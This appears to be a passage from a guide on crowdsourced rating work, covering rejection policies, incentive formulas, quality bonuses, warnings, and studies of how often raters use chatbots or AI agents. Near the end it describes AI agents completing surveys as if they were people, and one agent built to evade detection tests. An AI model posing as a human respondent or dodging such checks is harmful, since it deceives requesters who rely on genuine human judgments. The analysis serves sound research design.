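Some measures reduce the need for appeals by helping raters avoid rejection. The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers to state the grounds for rejection in the consent form and to explain that participants can withdraw to avoid one. Prolific and Connect call this returning a submission. The rater usually gives up the fee but has no rejection recorded, which is fair to someone who stops early but much less fair to someone who has finished the work. Edelman and colleagues suggest giving an example of an acceptable written answer and, where possible, letting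 people redo unsatisfactory work.

Requesters can also check for carelessness early. Niv Lab, a research group that runs online experiments, uses software that can turn away participants it flags as careless during a task. The group's ethics board allows this only in the first 5 to 10 minutes. After that, the lab must pay participants in proportion to the time they spent, so a careful participant who is wrongly flagged does at most ten minutes of unpaid work.

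A platform could also combine weak flags from many studies before acting, as CloudResearch did on Mechanical Turk. If each rater completes ten studies that use the imagined check, and its errors are independent, about 62% of careless raters will get at least three flags, compared with 4% of careful ones. This separates the two groups better than a single study, which flags 30% of careless raters and 8% of careful ones, and every rater can receive full pay in the meantime. But the errors often aren't independent. A careful rater who writes briefly will fail the same length check repeatedly, so the platform would need flags from different kinds of checks. It would also have to let raters contest being blocked, since they would have no individual rejection to dispute.

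## How pay thresholds change the answers

The calculations so far have used fixed error rates for each check. Once pay depends on a check, raters have a reason to find out what passes it, and rating carefully may not be the easiest way to pass.

### When care pays

Suppose a rater chooses between careful work and careless work made to pass. Careful work costs the rater c in time and effort, and the requester approves it with probability 1 − f, where f is the false positive rate. Careless work costs d and passes with probability q. If the pay is P, the rater expects to gain P(1 − f) − c from careful work and Pq − d from careless work. Care pays at least as well when

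P(1 − f − q) ≥ c − d.

In this example, careful work costs the rater $1.00 and random clicking costs $0.10. When the answers are all good, the filter that rejects five equal scores approves 92% of careful submissions and 99.8% of random ones, as calculated earlier. The difference in approval rates is −0.078, so no fee is high enough to make careful work more profitable than random clicking. With a $2 fee, the careful rater expects to gain $0.84 and the random clicker $1.90. Raising the fee to $10 increases the clicker's advantage by another 62 cents. Paying everyone regardless of the filter would be better, since the clicker's advantage would then stay at 90 cents whatever the fee.

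A known-answer check that fails 10% of careful raters and passes 5% of careless ones works much better. Careful work now beats careless work when 0.85P is at least $0.90, so the fee P must be about $1.06. At that fee, a careful rater expects to earn 95 cents for work that costs them $1.00, and would do better to skip the task. The fee has to reach $1.11 before careful work covers its cost.

The table applies the same costs to other checks. It assumes that a careful rater gets each known-answer item right 95% of the time, except in the third row, which uses the figures above.

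| Check | Careful raters who fail (f) | Careless raters who pass (q) | Fee at which care beats carelessness | Fee at which care covers its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five scores not all equal | 8% | 99.8% | None | $1.09 |
| One gold item with two options | 5% | 50% | $2.00 | $1.05 |
| Known-answer check described above | 10% | 5% | $1.06 | $1.11 |
| Five degraded pairs, all ranked correctly | 23% | 1% | $1.18 | $1.29 |
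| Five degraded pairs, one miss allowed | 2% | 9% | $1.01 | $1.02 |

The formula's q should be the value for the most profitable trick available, which may not be the one careless raters use now. Someone who gives every answer a 4 always fails the spread filter. If that were the only way to be careless, a fee of 98 cents would make careful rating the better choice. But the same person can alternate between 4 and 5, which takes no longer and always passes. A filter that caught careless raters when the requester tested it may therefore catch almost none once pay depends on it.

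### What the model leaves out

Taken literally, the model predicts that nearly everyone will cheat when the check is weak. Many people don't, because they would feel dishonest, and that feeling acts as an extra penalty for careless work. Others find the outputs interesting, so careful work feels like less effort.

Reputation matters too. If a rejection also costs the rater future work worth R, the condition becomes

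(P + R)(1 − f − q) ≥ c − d.

A concern for reputation therefore magnifies a check's effect, whether good or bad. If R is $5, careful rating is the better choice at any fee under the known-answer check, but the spread filter puts careful raters at a further disadvantage of 39 cents.

Raters also act on what they believe about the rule. Someone who expects a person to read every written reason may work carefully even if a script only counts the characters. This effect weakens as raters submit more work and notice what gets approved.

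The model allows only two levels of effort, but raters can choose something in between. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that each further gain in quality takes a rater more effort than the last, so raters are most tempted to give up the last few points of accuracy. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects a bonus for passing a test on n gold items. If a rater's effort were fixed safely above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck would shrink exponentially as n grew. But a rater who knows the test is precise can ease off until they are just above the mark. Even under the best contract, the variance of the outcome then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 to 100 gold items reduces it by a little more than half.

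### Experiments with quality bonuses

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses in randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk. For the first experiment, they had 1,000 workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which they had planted 20 typos. Everyone could earn a base fee of $0.50. One third of the workers heard nothing about a bonus, one third got an extra $1 whatever they did, and one third could earn an extra $1 by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. The researchers also told half of the workers that finding a single typo would guarantee the base fee.

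Without that guarantee, the conditional bonus led workers to find 1.3 more typos on average. The unconditional dollar did just as well but brought pay to $1.50 per worker. With the conditional bonus, pay averaged $0.97 because just under half of the workers earned it.

The guarantee lowered quality. Workers who had it found 1.5 fewer typos when there was no bonus and 1.3 fewer when the one-dollar bonus was unconditional. Ho and colleagues infer that workers normally work harder because they fear their work will be rejected. This would also explain why the unconditional bonus helped, since workers would have had more money to lose.

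That supports keeping the threat of rejection. But among workers who could earn the conditional bonus, the guarantee made no significant difference. A requester who promises the base fee for minimal effort and pays a bonus for accuracy might therefore lose little quality, without putting careful raters' records at risk.

Further experiments varied the bonus target and amount. Workers did better when the bonus required finding 25% or 75% of the typos others had found, although the evidence for the 25% target was weaker. A 100% target had no clear benefit, perhaps because some workers gave up. A 5-cent bonus had little effect. For bonuses between nothing and $1, workers found about 1.4 more typos per extra dollar, and most of the gain came before the bonus reached $1.

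The wording of the threshold also mattered. Workers promised a bonus for "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer typos than workers promised one for 25% of the typos that others found, even though 25% of 20 typos is five. The first group did not stop reading any earlier. The second group didn't know how many typos there were, so they may have aimed higher than they needed to.

Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks, all with a base fee of $0.50 and a possible bonus of $1:

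| Task | Accuracy needed for the bonus | Did workers who took longer do better? | Did the bonus help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 75% of the typos others found | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute | Yes |
| Deciding whether 20 pairs of images were identical | 80% of pairs | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute | Yes |
| Transcribing two handwritten texts | 90% of words in one text | No | Not clearly |
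| Transcribing ten clips of accented speech | 80%, 85% or 90% of words in five clips | No | No |

The bonus helped on tasks where extra effort seemed to produce better work. Without a bonus, workers transcribed 95% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but spending longer on the clips did not seem to help them understand the accents.

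A requester can look for the same pattern by running a small pilot at fixed pay and checking whether raters who take longer are more accurate. This check is sensible but rough, because the comparison covers only four tasks, raters who take longer may differ in other ways, and recorded time includes breaks.

None of the four tasks involved giving an opinion. Checking a summary against its source is a lot like proofreading, so a bonus might well help. Judging the quality of a translation may be more like transcribing speech in a difficult accent. In the German translation study described earlier, even raters who reliably noticed substituted words ranked a human translation last, and a bonus could hardly have given them the skill they lacked.

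### Paying for accuracy, length or spread

A bonus for accuracy is harder to earn without doing the work. A worker has to read the article to find 15 typos, and someone who guesses on the 20 image pairs has only a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right. But raters can earn a bonus for long reasons or varied scores without opening the outputs.

Such bonuses also distort the answers of careful raters. A rater who honestly scores five answers 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 has a standard deviation of 0.49 if the script divides by the number of scores, and so misses a bonus that requires 0.5. Changing one 4 to a 3 raises the standard deviation to 0.75 and earns the bonus, but it gives a good answer a lower score than the rater thinks it deserves. A length bonus does less harm to the scores, but it pays raters to add filler that makes the useful part of their writing harder to find.

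The accuracy measure still has to be good. If a requester has no known answers and pays for agreement with the majority, raters earn more by predicting the majority's opinion than by giving their own. That may be harmless when raters are counting errors, but it defeats the purpose of asking for their own opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive.

Raters must also be unable to recognize the gold items, or they can save their effort for those. Liu and colleagues chose realistic ones using a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and took the comparisons where its confidence was highest. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the human choice in more than 90% of the top tenth of comparisons by confidence.

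They then tried these gold items and ordinary instructed items with 90 people on Prolific. On the remaining comparisons, the accuracy gap between people who got every check right and people who missed at least one was larger for the realistic gold items. This supports using gold items to decide who earns a bonus, but it does not show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because the test compared only kinds of question.

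An accuracy of 90% would also be too low for gold items that determine pay. If one in ten gold items had the wrong answer recorded, a rater who answered ten of them correctly would be marked right on all ten only 35% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the items the model selects, which should remove many of the bad ones.

### Warning raters

Warning raters that the requester can detect carelessness costs less than paying a bonus. *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* (Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues, 2024) tested such warnings on 812 people on Mechanical Turk who filled in a 300-item personality questionnaire. One group saw no warning. Another read that the survey could detect careless or random answers and that anyone caught giving them would get no credit. A third had to type out the same warning before continuing.

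Showing the warning had no significant effect on any of nine measures of carelessness. Many people probably didn't read it. The page had 56 words, which take about 13 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, but half the participants spent no more than 8 seconds on it. The study could have missed a small benefit, since it was designed to detect differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more.

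People who typed out the warning did slightly better on five measures, by 0.16 to 0.25 standard deviations. They answered related questions more consistently and described themselves as more diligent. But they did not fail significantly fewer attention checks or spend longer on each page. One of the five measures was rating spread, which random clicking would also increase.

More people dropped out when they saw that they had to type the warning. In that group 229 people finished, compared with 289 in the group without a warning. The typing may have made people more careful, or it may have led careless people to quit. Brühlmann and colleagues suggest that a required open question might work just as well. Typing the warning took five minutes on average, a third of the time the researchers had planned to pay for.

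Earlier studies of warnings gave mixed results. Brühlmann and colleagues cite one in which a warning raised pass rates on attention checks by eight percentage points and another in which people became careless later in the survey. A third found no benefit. A requester loses little by stating the rule, and raters deserve to know it, but stating it is a poor substitute for an effective check.

### How often raters use AI

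Raters can use a chatbot to write their reasons and choose their scores. Sehgal and colleagues measured how often this happens using data from 408 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories for an earlier study and later supplied lists of their Prolific submissions. For each of 712,930 submissions, they looked for ChatGPT messages sent between its start and finish. The researchers then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer.

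People used assistance in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%. Most (68%) used it at least once, but few used it often. The top 5%, or 21 people, made 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.40%. The researchers found no increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

Requesters approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions on which they made a decision, compared with 99.7% of the others. On a $2 task, that difference lowers the expected payment by a fifth of a cent. In 60 of the assisted submissions with a payment decision, the chat contained the study's instruction not to use AI. Requesters paid for all 60, possibly because they didn't know AI had been used.

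People completed 99% of submissions without visible help from ChatGPT, even though the penalty was too small to deter anyone who cared only about money. Some of them were probably being honest. ChatGPT may also save little effort on many studies, since ticking a box is quicker than pasting in the question. A submission written without AI can still be careless.

Of the assisted submissions, 53% involved bounded answers, such as choices, ratings or numbers, and 58% involved free text, with some involving both. Prolific's optional detector for chatbot use covers only free text, so it would miss a rater who asks ChatGPT which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice.

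The 1% figure may be too low, because 76% of the 408 people also used other AI services more than once a month, and the researchers did not have those histories. If people used those services for help as often as they used ChatGPT, the rate would be about 2%. People who cheat a lot may also have been less willing to share their records. But the figure may be too high for Prolific users in general, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, while only 63% of Prolific users in a related survey did.

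The language model's judgments matched the lead author's on 88 of 100 submissions. Its mistakes matter little because participants sent ChatGPT a message of any kind during only 1.76% of submissions, so the rate of requests for help would be low even if every message had been one.

The figure is also an average over more than 127,000 studies of every kind, which is a larger problem for anyone requesting ratings. Participants could use AI far more in a long task where they have to explain every rating in writing than in a two-minute questionnaire.

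### Why other estimates are higher

Other recent studies report much higher figures, partly because they count different things:

- Xu and Malkin looked at people who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI.
- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents, which complete a survey on a person's behalf. They counted anyone who failed at least one of five tests, such as a check for typing patterns unlike a person's.

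| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% | Not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected of using AI in a five-minute survey | 8% | 83.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed a test for AI agents | 6.0% | 41.0% |

The figures for Prolific are closer than they look. The 8% is four people out of 50. In two variants of the survey, only one of another 100 people on Prolific was flagged, which makes the combined rate 3.3%. The 6.0% who failed a test compares with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person, and the difference was not statistically significant.

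Mechanical Turk was clearly worse, but even there the numbers are uncertain. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, some people may have said they used AI only because they were clicking at random. About 41% came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests some accounts were working together. Failure rates ranged from 8.6% to 19.6% on the other five platforms that Zhang and colleagues tested.

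Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed AI had written. This is the share of researchers who ever suspected a case, so it cannot be compared with a share of submissions. More experienced researchers reported such answers more often, perhaps because each extra project is another chance to come across them.

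### Generated text and length checks

Chatbot answers easily pass length checks. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, suspected AI answers to one open question had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for other answers. A 20-word minimum would have flagged at most half of the suspected AI answers and at least half of the others. When asked the shape of a red ball, 41% of suspected AI users wrote more than one word, while 6% of other respondents did.

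A higher minimum length increases the pay needed to make care worthwhile. If a requester raises the minimum from 50 to 500 characters, a careful rater has to write about 80 more words, which takes two minutes at 40 words a minute. Someone using a chatbot waits only a few more seconds, so in the formula c rises and d hardly changes.

Generated reasons will usually pass checks on grammar, relevance and specificity too. Minimum working times don't help much either. Suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds over the survey and the others 372, though the difference was not statistically significant. Yet 64% of the researchers who had noticed AI use told Velutharambath and colleagues that unusually fast work was one of the signs, perhaps because they could only report the cases they noticed, and fast ones are easier to notice.

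Some raters compare the outputs properly and then ask a chatbot to help word their reasons, particularly when writing in a second language, so a chatbot-written reason does not prove that the scores are careless. Xu and Malkin could not tell these raters from those who had the chatbot do the whole task.

Known-answer checks are also vulnerable. The earlier fee of $1.06 assumed that careless work passes 5% of the time, which is plausible for guessing but not for a capable model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 12 of 13 models agreed with three PhD students with backgrounds in political science about as well as the students agreed with one another, and better than crowdworkers did. The students had no training or practice on the tasks, so a trained team would probably have agreed more closely. If a model passes as often as a careful person, f + q is 1 and no fee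 makes care the better choice. The labels might still be accurate, but a requester who wanted to know what people prefer would have paid for a model's opinion instead.

### Present countermeasures

The simplest measure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin asked participants on Prolific to agree to this, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none, though the samples are too small to rule out chance. Velutharambath and colleagues caution that such a request might give some people the idea of using AI.

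Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use from 84% to at least 27%, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it, so that requesters can see which submissions to read. Requesters who do this should tell raters what they record.

Prolific now offers two kinds of authenticity check. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, one looks for AI agents by combining more than 20 signals, such as mouse movements and pacing, and works with any type of question. The other looks for people who copy and paste from tools like ChatGPT, and covers only free-text answers. A person who gets a rating from a chatbot in another window and then selects it by hand could pass both checks.

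Prolific also promises to refund requesters twice the cost of any submission that its agent check flags, for eligible studies published after 31 March 2026. The refund does not cover submissions from agents that the check misses or from people who get help from a chatbot, and it does not measure how many of these get through.

Good tests can catch most agents for now. Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every agent built by experts who did not know which tests to expect. One agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, evaded detection every time, but it cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

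Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, note that this protection is purely economic and that AI is getting cheaper. The protection is already weaker for better-paid work. An agent at that price could make a profit on a single half-hour task at the $28 to $90 an hour paid in the Community Alignment project. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect platforms to rely more on cameras and biometric checks, which would be harder to fool but also put off people with good reasons to guard their privacy. For a requester who wants ratings from a broad range of people, losing those raters could do more damage than a small share of AI-assisted submissions.
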